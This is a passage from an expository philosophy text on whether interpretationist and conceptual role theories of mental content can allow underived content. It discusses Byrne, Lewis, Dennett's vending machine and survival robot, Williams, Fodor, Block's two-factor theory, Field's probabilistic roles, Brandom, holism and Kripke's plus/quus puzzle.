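*x* believes that *p* if and only if an Ideal Interpreter who had the relevant information about *x* would judge that *x* believes that *p*.

The solitary walker now keeps her belief, and no endless series of real interpreters is needed. But the right-hand side of the formula still mentions a judgement, and it matters which judgement it is. Under the formula, whether the Ideal Interpreter's judgement is about the walker's belief depends on what a further Ideal Interpreter would say about the first one.

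Byrne concludes that the formula, even if true, can't explain what having a belief consists in. He compares it with the claim that something is morally good if and only if an impartial observer would judge it to be good. Someone could accept this claim without thinking that the observer's judgement makes the thing good, since the observer might just be excellent at recognising goodness. Similarly, an Ideal Interpreter might be excellent at recognising beliefs that people have independently of the interpretation. The formula is therefore compatible with underived content but doesn't explain it.

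Byrne also argues that the formula is false. He imagines someone with astonishing powers of perception who has overwhelming evidence that nobody is observing him and therefore believes that nobody is interpreting him. If an interpreter started to observe him, however discreetly, he would notice and lose the belief. So no interpreter who has to watch him could correctly attribute the belief to him.

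In a more ordinary case of Byrne's, a walker glimpses a rabbit in long grass, gives no sign of having noticed it, and has forgotten it by the time she gets home. She believed for a moment that there was a rabbit ahead, and she would have told a rabbit hunter about it if she had met one just afterwards. But she didn't meet one, so an interpreter who knows only what she actually did has no reason to attribute the belief to her. Byrne doesn't think looking inside the walker's head would help, because it isn't a conceptual truth that the interpreter could work out the belief from what she found there.

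The obvious remedy is to tell the interpreter what the walker would have done in any number of other situations. Byrne objects that real interpreters, such as neighbours and anthropologists, never have such knowledge, and their methods were supposed to be the model for hers. A further problem is that an interpreter who has all the relevant facts and applies the rules without error is no longer needed, because the facts and rules already determine the answer. Byrne reserves the name "interpretivism" for views on which the interpreter is indispensable, so he says that Lewis, who asked what determines Karl's beliefs and not how anyone could discover them, is "certainly not an interpretivist".

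### An assignment that nobody makes

For Lewis, an interpretation can be a function in the mathematical sense, which takes a subject at a time and returns a set of beliefs and desires. Let *R*(*i*, *F*) be a measure of how well an interpretation *i* meets the constraints *C*, given the facts *F*. Then

*S* believes that *p* if and only if the interpretation *i* with the highest value of *R*(*i*, *F*) assigns *S* the belief that *p*.

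Nobody has to work out which interpretation this is, just as there is a shortest route through any twenty towns even if nobody has calculated it. So step 1 of the regress argument is false on this reading, because no interpreter assigns anything. Step 2 is true but irrelevant, because a function isn't an act of interpreting.

A critic has to reformulate the argument, perhaps by claiming that *F* or *C* includes facts about what some state already represents, so that the theory leaves at least those contents unexplained. Whether she is right depends on how the interpretationist specifies *F* and *C*.

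Davidson's version is vulnerable because of *F*. His interpreter starts from information about which sentences a speaker holds true, and holding a sentence true is an attitude. Byrne thinks this attitude is in the "same leaky boat" as the beliefs and meanings that Davidson leaves out of the data. Lewis avoids this problem by starting from the physical facts alone.

Lewis's principle of charity, *C*, poses a problem because it compares Karl with us. The comparison can help settle what Karl believes if our own beliefs already have definite contents, but it can't settle what those contents are. Suppose a perverse interpretation swaps rain and sunshine in everyone's thoughts at once. People would resemble each other just as closely under this interpretation as under the ordinary one, so requiring resemblance can't rule it out. An interpretationist who wants to explain the contents of everyone's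 beliefs has to state the standards for interpretation directly, for example by requiring that people mostly believe what their evidence supports.

Dennett's standard of prediction raises a similar question. A good interpretation is supposed to make behaviour easy to predict, but easy for whom? If the answer is "for people like us", facts about thinkers come back in, although these might only be facts about how fast people can calculate, which don't concern content. Another option is to measure how briefly one can describe the behaviour. The length of a description depends on the language one uses, but only within limits. For any two general-purpose programming languages *U* and *V*, the lengths *K* of the shortest programs that print out a record *x* satisfy

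*K*ᵤ(*x*) ≤ *K*ᵥ(*x*) + *c*.

Here *c* is the length of a program in *U* that can run any program written in *V*, so it is the same for every record. The choice of language therefore makes little difference if a record of behaviour is long enough, but it could decide whether a short record has a pattern at all. So brevity doesn't require an interpreter, but it leaves the choice of language arbitrary.

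Appealing to rationality need not smuggle in content, though it might seem a clearer case of smuggling because only a thinker can be rational. We can judge how rational a subject *would* be under a proposed interpretation without first settling what she thinks. For example, as a matter of logic, any interpretation that assigns her both the belief that *p* and the belief that not-*p* makes her inconsistent, whatever the contents of her states turn out to be.

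The real difficulty, as with the umbrella and the dragon, is that requiring consistency and sensible choice rules out too few interpretations. Pautz's review *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams* describes a prehistoric woman, Sally, who steps aside when someone throws a rock at her. Suppose that stepping aside takes effort worth −1 to her. On the ordinary interpretation, being hit is worth −100 to her, and she is 95% sure that the rock will hit her if she stays put and certain that it will miss if she moves. Staying is then worth −95 and moving is worth −1. On a perverse interpretation, she longs for the pain, so being hit is worth +100. She thinks that the rock is flying away from her, but is 95% sure that stepping aside will magically bring it back. Staying is then worth 0 and moving is worth 95 − 1 = 94. Stepping aside is the sensible choice on both interpretations,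 so we can't tell from her action which is correct.

Williams excludes this interpretation the same way as the one about dragons, by appealing to what Sally has reason to believe and want. Facts about reasons are normative, meaning they concern what someone ought to think or want. They are not facts about what anyone has taken Sally to believe, so they don't restart the regress. But Pautz notes that Williams doesn't reduce them to natural facts, which matters to philosophers who want to explain content in purely natural terms. In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers thinks Williams would need to find a natural basis for rationality, which would be a huge task if it is possible at all. Chalmers would prefer to choose contents that make certain key inferences valid, meaning that those inferences never lead from truth to falsehood.

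The appeal to evidence threatens circularity more directly. Sally has reason to believe that a rock is coming towards her because she can see it coming. But seeing that something is coming is already a state with content, which interpretation hasn't yet explained.

### Starting from biological function

Williams deals with this by building up content in layers. He starts with perception and action, whose content he explains without appealing to interpretation. Following the philosopher Karen Neander, he holds that a perceptual state represents that something is *F* if the state has the function of being produced in response to things that are *F*. For example, a state of Sally's visual system might have the function of being produced in response to things that are approaching. It then represents something as approaching, and it misrepresents if a trick of the light sets it off. Similarly,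 he holds that a state of her motor system represents a movement, such as a step to the left, if the state has the function of producing that movement.

Williams can now use these contents to explain beliefs and desires. Sally's perceptions supply her evidence, and her motor states show what she is disposed to do in response. The correct interpretation is the one that makes her most rational given both. Her evidence is that something is approaching, so the correct interpretation assigns her the belief that a rock is on its way and the desire not to be hit. Williams then explains the meanings of words by the beliefs that people conventionally use sentences to express.

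This answers the rebuilt regress argument. Sally's functions come from history, not from anyone's opinion of her, so the contents that rest on them are also underived. But this answer requires accepting that some content does not depend on interpretation. As Chalmers puts it, the contents of perception and action are "not grounded in interpretivism". Interpretationism then becomes a theory of how a creature that already represents some things can come to have beliefs about many more.

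Chalmers doubts that interpretation is needed even for that. In what Williams calls the bubble puzzle, Sally perceives and acts on only a small region around her, so a perverse interpretation could fit all her perceptions and actions and still scramble her thoughts about everything further away. Williams uses the norms of good reasoning to exclude such interpretations. Chalmers thinks perception alone could rule out most of them. Suppose Sally can see for 100 metres, and her vision represents some things as a metre apart. If she can use the same concept in thought, she can put 200 such distances end to end and think about something 200 metres away. The concept keeps the content it had in perception, so much less depends on the norms of good reasoning.

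In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) accepts another counterintuitive consequence. If atoms in a lifeless universe came together by chance to form an exact copy of Sally looking at a tomato, the copy would have no evolutionary history, so her states would have no functions. Williams concludes that her experience wouldn't represent anything red and round, and would give her no reason to believe that such a thing was in front of her. He admits that he finds the opposite conclusion somewhat hard to resist. But he is just as tempted to say that her experience is *supposed* to be caused by something red, and he thinks both temptations involve the same mistake.

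### The coin machine and the survival robot

Machines have no biological ancestors either, and whatever functions they have seem to come from the people who build and use them. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), Dennett describes a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a physical state he calls Q, and so does a metal slug of the right weight and dimensions. We call the machine's response to the slug a mistake only because its designers and owners wanted it to detect quarters. Nothing in the mechanism makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs.

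Dennett then supposes that the machine ends up in Panama. The quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 came from the same metal stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines couldn't tell the two coins apart. The machine goes into the same physical state for both, but now the balboas are the right coins and the quarters are slugs. According to Dennett, what that state means the first time someone puts in a balboa depends on how the machine got there. If the owner of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect balboas, it has detected one correctly. If it arrived by accident, its state means nothing until someone sees a use for the machine.

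Most philosophers would agree with this about a vending machine. Dennett controversially claims that the same holds for people. He imagines taking a man called Jones to a planet with no horses but with "schmorses", which only a trained biologist could tell from horses. When Jones sees one, does he wrongly believe that it is a horse or rightly believe that it is a schmorse? Dennett thinks that there may be no answer, while his opponents think that there must be one, even if nobody can discover it.

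He supports this with a story about a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and must stay unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for four hundred years. A fixed building would be at risk if somebody wanted to put a road through it, so the sleeper installs the capsule in a giant robot. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with rival robots that are looking after other sleepers. Since the sleeper can't foresee everything, the robot must also be able to form its own plans, and some of these may go badly wrong. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission.

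Dennett's opponents hold that artefacts have only derived content, so they must say that the robot only seems to plan and decide. Dennett replies by drawing on the biologist Richard Dawkins, who describes organisms as survival machines for their genes. If the robot's content is derived because someone built it to protect a sleeper, he argues, then human content is derived too, because natural selection produced human beings to protect and copy genes.

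Dennett says that nothing in natural selection represents anything, although it can favour a design for a reason, as it favoured hearts because they pump blood. He considers this an advantage because the chain of derivation ends with a process that has no thoughts, and so no content to explain.

This stops the regress, but it also changes what "derived" means. The walker's pencilled line has derived content because someone with thoughts uses it to represent a path. Natural selection has no thoughts, so by this standard human content is underived even if everything Dennett says about evolution is true. He has shown that content can have a history even if no one authored it.

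The robot is a better test case. Its builder had thoughts, but he is unconscious, and nobody may ever interpret the robot as it moves around looking for fuel. If its states are about fuel only because he meant them to be, their content is derived. If they are about fuel because of how the robot uses them to keep itself running, the builder is only part of their causal history. Fred Dretske took a view of this kind. In a letter to Dennett, he allowed that an artefact could acquire original content by learning from its surroundings, but thought that it couldn't have any when it was first built. Dennett objects that there is no clear point at which learning stops and a state's meaning becomes fixed. He adds that if learning can give states a meaning, evolution should be able to do the same for innate ones.

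Dennett's more radical claim is that content is often indeterminate. A frog will snap at a lead pellet as readily as at a fly. One could say that its eye wrongly signalled a fly, or that its eye correctly signalled a small dark moving thing and the mistake came later. Dennett thinks the best one can do is ask which description makes most sense of the frog's design, and that if two do equally well, neither is the real one.

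### Searle, Haugeland and Fodor

John Searle distinguishes intrinsic intentionality from derived and as-if intentionality. A thirsty man's desire for a drink has intrinsic intentionality. A French sentence that means "I am thirsty" has derived intentionality, because it gets its meaning from French speakers. A gardener who says that her lawn is thirsty is only describing it as if it wanted something. Searle argues that anyone who gives up the distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality will have to find minds everywhere, since even water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom. On his view, a successful prediction from the intentional stance shows only as-if intentionality.

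Dennett has a good answer to the examples of the lawn and the water, because his test excludes them for the same reason it excludes the lectern. It doesn't exclude the survival robot, so Searle needs to say what the robot lacks. Searle thinks that brains produce intrinsic intentionality through their biology, and that this intentionality is closely connected with consciousness. But naming a property that brains have and robots lack doesn't explain how that property makes a thought be about one thing rather than another.

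Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness isn't enough for meaning. He imagines someone copying Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose, yet the signs have meaning only for other people. The example shows that being conscious of a symbol doesn't give it a meaning for the person who writes it, but not that consciousness contributes nothing to content, because the copier presumably has many other thoughts, including some about the shapes he is drawing.

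John Haugeland's case for original intentionality is more modest. In "The Intentionality All-Stars" (1990), he gives the example of a secret signal, which gets its content from an agreement between two people. That agreement may get its own content from something else, but this can't go on forever, so some intentionality must be original. Haugeland doesn't claim that it is mysterious or that only brains can have it. He thinks calling it original only marks where an explanation is needed, and he treats Dennett's theory as one attempt to give that explanation. Dennett lists Haugeland as an ally. Haugeland's argument is sound, and Dennett can accept it. On Haugeland's definition, derived content comes from something that already has the same content. Natural selection has no contents to pass on, so the first creatures with beliefs had original intentionality.

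Jerry Fodor's disagreement with Dennett is more fundamental. When Dennett brought up the vending machine in a discussion, Fodor dismissed it as irrelevant, arguing that artefacts have only derived intentionality. That is a reasonable reply about a vending machine, but for the survival robot it assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether an artefact can have more than derived intentionality.

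Fodor has a better objection to the appeal to evolution. In "Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin" (1996), he argues that natural selection can't favour a trait *for* one property rather than another if the two always occur together. A breeder can, because she can have only one of the properties in mind, but natural selection has no mind. So if Dennett explains minds by what evolution selected for, he relies on a distinction that only minds can draw.

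This goes too far. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the distinction with a toy that sorts balls through holes of different sizes. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. A small red ball would have got there too, whether or not anyone thought about size. Similarly, a silent heart that pumped blood would have kept an animal alive, and a noisy one that didn't pump would not. So there can be facts about what evolution selected for without anyone to interpret them, and Dennett needs such facts if he wants natural selection to end the regress.

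Evolutionary history may not settle what a signal is about. Frogs that snapped at small dark things left more offspring because those things were usually food. The frog's eye responded to the darkness, but responding was useful because of the food, so it isn't obvious which of the two the signal is about. Fodor and Dennett agree that evolution doesn't decide this, but they draw different conclusions. Fodor thinks that content is determinate and must therefore come from something else. He suggests that "horse" means *horse* because cows sometimes cause people to say it only because horses do, while horses would cause it even if cows didn't. Dennett replies that the word might still mean *horse or anything that looks like one*, and that Fodor could exclude this only by trusting introspection or by asking what the word is for.

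So whether an interpretationist can allow underived content depends on what she means by an interpretation, and on what she is willing to assume.

| Version of interpretationism | Does it allow underived content? | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Actual interpreter | No | Each thinker's content depends on someone else's, without end |
| Actual people who interpret each other (Davidson) | Not for a single thinker | Nobody's thoughts come first, but solitary thinkers are impossible and the origin of content is unexplained |
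| Ideal interpreter | Yes, but without explaining it | Something other than her judgement must make the belief what it is |
| Abstract assignment based on physical facts (Lewis) | Yes | The constraints must not refer to anyone's existing beliefs, and probably have to include norms of rationality |
| Abstract assignment based on biological functions (Williams) | Yes | Perception and action get their content without interpretation, and a creature with no history has none |
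| Assignment that draws on what natural selection favoured (Dennett) | Yes, although Dennett calls it derived | Some facts about what evolution selected for must hold without an interpreter, and content is sometimes indeterminate |

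## Conceptual role semantics: content as a part played in reasoning

Interpretationists such as Williams apply the standards of good reasoning to a whole person at once, while conceptual role theorists can begin with a single word or concept and ask how a thinker uses it in reasoning. The easiest word to begin with is "and".

### Two rules for "and"

The introduction rule for "and" lets a thinker who accepts *p* and accepts *q* infer "*p* and *q*". The elimination rule lets her infer *p*, and also *q*, from "*p* and *q*". Suppose Anna is learning a foreign language and notices that its speakers follow the same rules for "blen". Someone who accepts that the shop is shut and that it is raining will also accept the two sentences joined by "blen", and someone who accepts the joined sentence will accept each half. Anna would surely conclude that "blen" means "and", and it is hard to think what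 else she would need to know first.

In *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, Harman (1987) applies the idea to concepts. A concept *C* expresses conjunction if it combines two thoughts *P* and *Q* into a third thought, *C*(*P*, *Q*), which *P* and *Q* together immediately imply and which immediately implies each of them. Harman partly explains immediate implication by what a thinker tends to do. If *P* and *R* immediately imply *Q* for Anna, then when she accepts *P* and *R* and considers whether *Q*, she is strongly disposed to accept *Q* unless she gives up *P* or *R*. Similarly, a concept *N* expresses negation if the thought *N*(*P*) is obviously inconsistent with *P* and anything else obviously inconsistent with *P* immediately implies *N*(*P*).

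Even the meaning of "and" is open to some doubt, since the same electronic circuit computes "and" or "or" depending on which voltage we take to stand for truth. "And" is also an unusual word because it isn't about anything in the world. Harman thinks perception matters more for a concept like *green*, though inference still contributes. People treat greenness as a lasting feature of objects and as a sign that some fruits are unripe, and they infer that what is red all over isn't green.

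### What Block wanted a theory of meaning to explain

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, describes a sentence's conceptual role as its causal role in reasoning and deliberation, and more generally in whatever happens between what a thinker senses and what she does. A word's role is its contribution to the roles of sentences. A thought's conceptual role excludes some of its effects. Block compares it to the culinary role of herring, which includes only the causes and effects that bear on human dining. If herring sometimes amuse penguins, that isn't part of their culinary role. Similarly, if happy thoughts strengthen the immune system, that effect is irrelevant to what they mean.

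Block assumes that people think with internal symbols that have reusable parts, partly because of how many thoughts a person could have. Thoughts of the form *n* × *m* = *q*, with twelve-digit numbers for *n* and *m* and a 24-digit number for *q*, number more than 10⁴⁵, far more than the seconds since the universe began. He writes the internal symbols in capitals. An internal arrow might mean "if … then" because of how FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL interacts with other sentences. It tends to produce FELIX IS AN ANIMAL when combined with FELIX IS A CAT, and FELIX IS NOT A CAT when combined with FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL. If the question is whether Felix is an animal, it tends to start a search for FELIX IS A CAT.

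Block set eight tasks for a theory of meaning and argued that conceptual role theorists could handle them all. He admits that he chose the tasks to make the theory look good, so the theorists' success is weaker evidence for it than it may seem.

| Task | Answer in terms of conceptual role |
|---|---|
| Relate meaning to reference and truth | A word's role settles how it refers, for example through a chain of causes, but not what it refers to |
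| Explain what makes an expression meaningful | "Cat" has a suitable role in thought and "glurg" has none |
| Explain why the same marks can mean different things in different systems | A role is always a role in some system |
| Explain how the meanings of words and sentences are related | A word's meaning is its contribution to the roles of sentences |
| Explain how grasping a meaning can affect the brain and behaviour | To grasp a meaning is to have a symbol with certain causes and effects |
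| Relate the content of thoughts to the meaning of words on a page | Words on a page inherit their roles from the symbols that people think with |
| Connect a word's meaning with learning and using it | To learn a word is to come to use it in the right way |
| Explain why reference and behaviour depend on different aspects of meaning | The role inside the head explains behaviour, while reference also depends on what is outside |

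Conceptual role semantics explains learning in a way that avoids a strange conclusion of Jerry Fodor's. Fodor argued that people learn a word by guessing its definition in terms they already have. But very few words have such definitions, so on this view a child could learn "chase" only by matching it with an inborn symbol, CHASE. The same reasoning applies to "zipper" and "meson", and evolution can hardly have prepared people for those. Block replies that people can learn a word without a definition. When he first studied physics, he learned how force is related to mass and how to get the right numbers in answers to problems, but nobody defined "force" for him in words he already knew.

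The sixth task concerns underived content, though Block defines his terms a little differently. People have to translate symbols with "inherited" meaning, such as the words on a page, into their own internal symbols to understand them, while symbols with "autonomous" meaning don't need translating. Block thinks internal symbols have autonomous meaning because of their roles, which they can have without anyone interpreting them. He recognises that this explains content only if one can describe the roles without mentioning what the symbols mean, and he calls that project daunting.

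Block applies the same idea to John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagines an English speaker who follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces fluent replies without understanding any Chinese. Defenders of artificial intelligence answered that the whole system of man and rulebook understands Chinese. Block thinks they need to explain what would make the symbols meaningful to the system. If the symbols have the roles they have in a Chinese speaker, he argues, then the system does understand. But the man might only be working out what a Chinese speaker would say, much as a modern physicist can work out what Aristotle would have said about motion without thinking as Aristotle did. For a conceptual role theorist, then, good replies are not enough for understanding. Blockhead, which only looks up its answers, would have no states with the right roles.

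### Field's definition

How can one tell whether two sentences have the same role? Hartry Field gave a precise answer in 1977, which Block reports:

*A* and *B* have the same conceptual role for a thinker if and only if, for every sentence *C*, P(*A* | *C*) = P(*B* | *C*).

Here P(*A* | *C*) is the probability the thinker gives to *A* on the supposition that *C*. It is usually defined as P(*A* and *C*) divided by P(*C*).

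Take two old names for Venus, "Hesperus" for the planet people saw in the evening and "Phosphorus" for the one they saw in the morning. Ben knows both names but thinks there is only a 10% chance that they name the same planet. Let *A* be "Hesperus is cloudy" and *B* be "Phosphorus is cloudy". Ben gives any planet a 40% chance of being cloudy, and he thinks that if there are two planets, the weather on one tells him nothing about the other. So P(*A*) = P(*B*) = 0.4, and so far the sentences look alike. But

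P(*A* and *B*) = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.184,

and so

P(*B* | *A*) = 0.184 / 0.4 = 0.46, while P(*A* | *A*) = 1.

If *C* is *A* itself, the two probabilities differ, so the sentences have different roles for Ben even though the names refer to the same planet. When he learns that Hesperus is cloudy, he becomes sure of one sentence but only slightly more confident of the other, and his behaviour may reflect that difference. Distinguishing the sentences in this way is an advantage over theories on which a name's meaning is just the thing it names.

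If Ben then studies astronomy and becomes 99% sure that there is only one planet, P(*B* | *A*) rises to 0.994, but the roles still differ. They become the same only when he is completely certain. In general, if we define conditional probability in the usual way, two sentences have the same role for a thinker exactly when she is certain that they are either both true or both false. So "Seven is prime" and "Paris is in France" have the same role for Ben if he is certain of both, which is awkward for the theory. A theorist could avoid this by also considering suppositions to which Ben gives zero probability, such as that Paris is in Spain, but would then have to explain conditional probability in some other way.

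Block has other reservations. Field's roles are patterns of probability, whereas Block wants causal roles. A rule for revising probabilities also can't explain how someone thinks of a new hypothesis, which is part of reasoning too. Harman calculates that such a rule would require about a billion conditional probabilities for thirty pieces of evidence, because they can combine in 2³⁰ ways. The rule must therefore be very different from how people actually reason. Dietz describes Field's roles as constraints on what degrees of belief are *reasonable*, which makes this difference less of a problem. But if the roles describe ideal reasoning, it is no longer obvious that they can explain what an ordinary, muddled thinker is thinking.

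### Twin Earth

Field's definition concerns only what goes on in a thinker's mind. In 1975, Hilary Putnam described a case which seems to show that meaning depends on more than that. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a substance that looks and tastes like H₂O but is chemically different. Anna has an exact duplicate there, Twin Anna. (People are mostly water, so an exact duplicate is impossible, but philosophers have found ways to repair the story.) Their internal symbols interact in exactly the same way, and both say "Water puts out fires", but Anna is talking about H₂O and Twin Anna is talking about XYZ. If a symbol's role includes only what happens inside the thinker, then two symbols can have the same role and refer to different things.

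Block responds by dividing meaning into two factors. The first, which he calls narrow meaning, is the short-armed role, which stops at the thinker's boundary. The second is whatever connects the thinker's symbols to things outside, perhaps a causal chain leading back to the local liquid. Anna and Twin Anna differ only in the second factor, while "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" differ only in the first.

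Block keeps the first factor, even though it can't determine what a thought is about, mainly because it explains behaviour. If Anna's trousers catch fire beside a swimming pool, she jumps in, and so does Twin Anna. It would be odd if these two jumps had no explanation in common. He also imagines a tour bus in which half the passengers come from each planet. The Earthlings prefer drinking water to drinking petrol, while the Twin Earthlings have no attitudes to water at all. A psychologist who counted this as a psychological difference would have to attribute it to something that had made no difference to the passengers' genes, their nerves or anything that had ever touched their bodies. So psychologists have some use for a classification that puts Anna and Twin Anna together. This doesn't prove that what they share deserves to be called content. Fodor accused Block of assuming that if you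 subtract a thought's relation to the world from its content, the remainder is still content. Block thinks this is a dispute about words, and is willing to call the first factor a determinant of meaning instead.

Block also claims that the first factor determines *how* a word refers. Suppose historians discovered that the man behind the stories about Moses was an Egyptian fig merchant who invented them all. Most of us would say that Moses did not do what the Bible describes, rather than that he never existed. According to Block, this shows that we use the name for whoever is at the start of the right causal chain, even if he fits none of our descriptions. This way of using the name is part of its role in our thinking, but who the man was depends on the history of the world.

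In 1992, Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what holds the two factors together, and why a sentence couldn't have the role of "Water is greenish" and yet be true if and only if three is a prime number. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, replies that anyone who thinks sentences have both roles and truth conditions faces this question. His argument about Moses gives him a better answer. If a word's role determines how it refers, then a sentence with the role of "Water is greenish" can be about different liquids on different planets, but it can't be about the number three. This reply depends on whether a role that lies entirely inside the thinker can determine how a word refers. If it can't, the second factor alone connects thoughts to the world, and a causal or teleological theorist could explain that connection without mentioning conceptual roles.

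### Roles that reach into the world

Harman thinks it was a mistake to confine conceptual roles to the head. On his view, a thought's content depends on the concepts in it, and a concept's content depends on its role in a person's psychology. That role includes her past, present and future relations to things in the world. One concept is the concept of red partly because people use it when they see red things, and another is the concept of danger partly because of how it affects what they do. These long-armed roles distinguish Anna from Twin Anna, because Anna uses H₂O for drinking and washing and Twin Anna uses XYZ, so Harman doesn't need a second factor.

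Block objects that Harman has to extend conceptual roles a long way. Suppose Anna flies to Twin Earth, lands in a lake and radios home, "Surrounded by water". Her word is connected with XYZ at that moment, but Putnam and Harman agree that what she says is false. So Harman has to say that a word's role depends on its *normal* context, which for Anna is Earth. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms, so Harman includes in the role what experts do with the word. Someone who overhears a conversation about Aristotle and misunderstands nearly all of it can still refer to him, so Harman would presumably have to include a chain of speakers going back more than two thousand years.

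Block concludes that Harman's long-armed roles include a theory of reference under another name. If we divided these roles at the skin, the inner part would be Block's first factor and the outer part would be his second. Block may be right that the two theories can use the same facts. One difference is that Harman can deny that the inner part has any meaning by itself, while Block needs it to be at least a separate ingredient of meaning. Harman also has to specify the normal context without appealing to what Anna means by "water", or his explanation of what she means will be circular.

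### Brandom's inferentialism

Block, Field and Harman explain roles by how thinkers actually reason or are disposed to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* contrasts them with philosophers who think content depends on the inferences people *ought* to make or are permitted to make. Robert Brandom sets out the best-known theory of this kind, which he calls inferentialism, in *Making It Explicit* (1994).

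Brandom starts from the practice of making claims and asking for reasons. If Ben says that the lamp is red, he commits himself to its being coloured, and he is no longer entitled to say that it is green all over. Others may ask him why he thinks it is red, and if he has no answer, they can stop treating him as entitled to the claim. Each speaker keeps score of what the others are committed to and entitled to. For Brandom, the content of Ben's claim depends on norms about what else it commits him to, what would entitle him to it, and what it rules out. A device that reliably buzzes in front of red things has no concept of red, because it doesn't treat anything as a reason for anything else.

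This version easily allows for mistakes. Ben may reason badly about the lamp, but his words keep their meaning because breaking the norms doesn't change them. But Brandom takes norms as basic, so he doesn't explain content in purely natural terms. He also thinks norms exist because members of a community hold each other to them. If so, what Ben means depends partly on how other people treat what he says, and it is doubtful whether he could have content independently of them. Davidson's triangle of two speakers and a table led to a similar result.

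### If every inference counts

Suppose Anna infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and Ben doesn't. If every inference contributes to a word's role, and its role determines its meaning, then they mean different things by "tiger". They also mean different things by "dangerous", since the same inference contributes to its role, and the difference spreads to every other word connected with either. If Ben then reads about a tiger attack and starts making the inference, all his words change their meanings. Fodor and Lepore argue that this form of holism makes meaning useless to psychologists. No two people would share a belief, and Ben couldn't deny what Anna had said, because he would mean something else by the words.

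One reply is to count only some inferences. The traditional candidates are the analytic ones, which are valid because of meaning alone, such as the inference from "vixen" to "fox". Many philosophers follow Quine in doubting that these differ in any principled way from the rest. Block adds that analytic inferences would be too few to tell some meanings apart, because those that seem analytic for "cat", such as the inference to "animal", also hold for "dog". Christopher Peacocke selects inferences that a thinker finds compelling without any further reason, and Paul Horwich selects the patterns of use that explain all the others. Block points out that the selected inferences needn't be analytic. They could help to fix narrow meaning, which has no truth conditions by itself, without guaranteeing the truth of anything.

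In 1986, Block preferred to replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity in meaning. He compared this with replacing belief by degrees of belief. An author may believe every sentence in her book and also believe that the book contains a mistake. This looks contradictory if belief is all or nothing, but she can reasonably be very confident of each sentence and also very confident that at least one of them is false. Perhaps Anna and Ben can understand each other because their words are close enough in meaning.

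For example, suppose that Anna infers "animal", "striped", "Asian" and "dangerous" from "tiger", and Ben infers "animal", "striped", "Asian" and "endangered". They share three inferences out of five. But we can count "striped" as shared only if they mean the same by it, and by hypothesis what they mean by "striped" is also only similar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection, which goes back to Fodor and Lepore. It is a serious problem for anyone who relies only on roles inside the head. Block and Harman can answer that "striped" connects both speakers with stripes, and then compare the rest of their inferences. One could also compare the overall shapes of the two networks without matching any words first, but several ways of matching them may then be equally good.

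Some theorists accept the holism. William Rapaport's *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* defends the view that an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions. He intends this as an account of how someone understands language from the inside.

### Rattling snakes

People can understand new sentences, and the usual explanation is that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. Fodor and Lepore argue that conceptual roles are not compositional in this way. Suppose Ben thinks that rattling snakes are especially dangerous. He infers "This is dangerous" from "This is a rattling snake", but he may not infer it from "This is rattling" or from "This is a snake". So the role of "rattling snake" includes an inference that he couldn't have worked out from the roles of the two words.

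A theorist who counts only some inferences as part of meaning can answer that this one is a belief of Ben's about snakes, not part of what the phrase means. Holists can't say this, but Block offers them another reply, which defines the meaning of a word as the pair ⟨*X*, *Y*⟩, where *X* is the set of all inferences *to* sentences containing the word and *Y* is the set of all inferences *from* such sentences. The inference about rattling snakes is then part of the meanings of "rattling" and "snake", so the meaning of the phrase still depends on the meanings of its parts.

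This satisfies the definition of compositionality, but compositionality was meant to explain how someone who knows the words can work out a new sentence. On Block's proposal, completely knowing the word "snake" would require knowing the role of every sentence that contains it, including the new one. Block answers that explaining how people process language is a job for psychologists, and that a philosopher of meaning only has to say what meaning is. That is a fair division of labour, but it leaves holists without the usual explanation of how people understand new sentences.

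Harman avoids part of the problem by giving roles to concepts rather than to whole beliefs. Most possible beliefs have never played any part in anyone's life. His example is the belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola. This belief has definite content. That content can't come from the belief's own history of use, so it must come from the uses of the concepts *bathe* and *Coca-Cola* in other thoughts. But Harman still has to say which of those uses matter.

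### Plus and quus

People are also disposed to make mistakes. If all their dispositions count toward what they mean, someone who regularly takes coyotes for dogs seems to mean *dog or coyote* by "dog", the same problem Fodor had with "horse".

Saul Kripke's example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) applies the same problem to arithmetic. He defines a function called quus, which one can write as

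*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose Ben has never added a number as large as 57, so all the sums he has done fit both plus and quus. He is then asked for 68 + 57. The right answer is 125 if he means plus and 5 if he means quus. What makes it true that he means plus?

The natural answer is that Ben is disposed to say 125, but a person can also be disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Ben tends to forget to carry the one, and would say 115. If his dispositions determine which function he means, then he means one whose value for 68 and 57 is 115, and his answer is correct. But his answer is wrong, because he meant addition and added badly.

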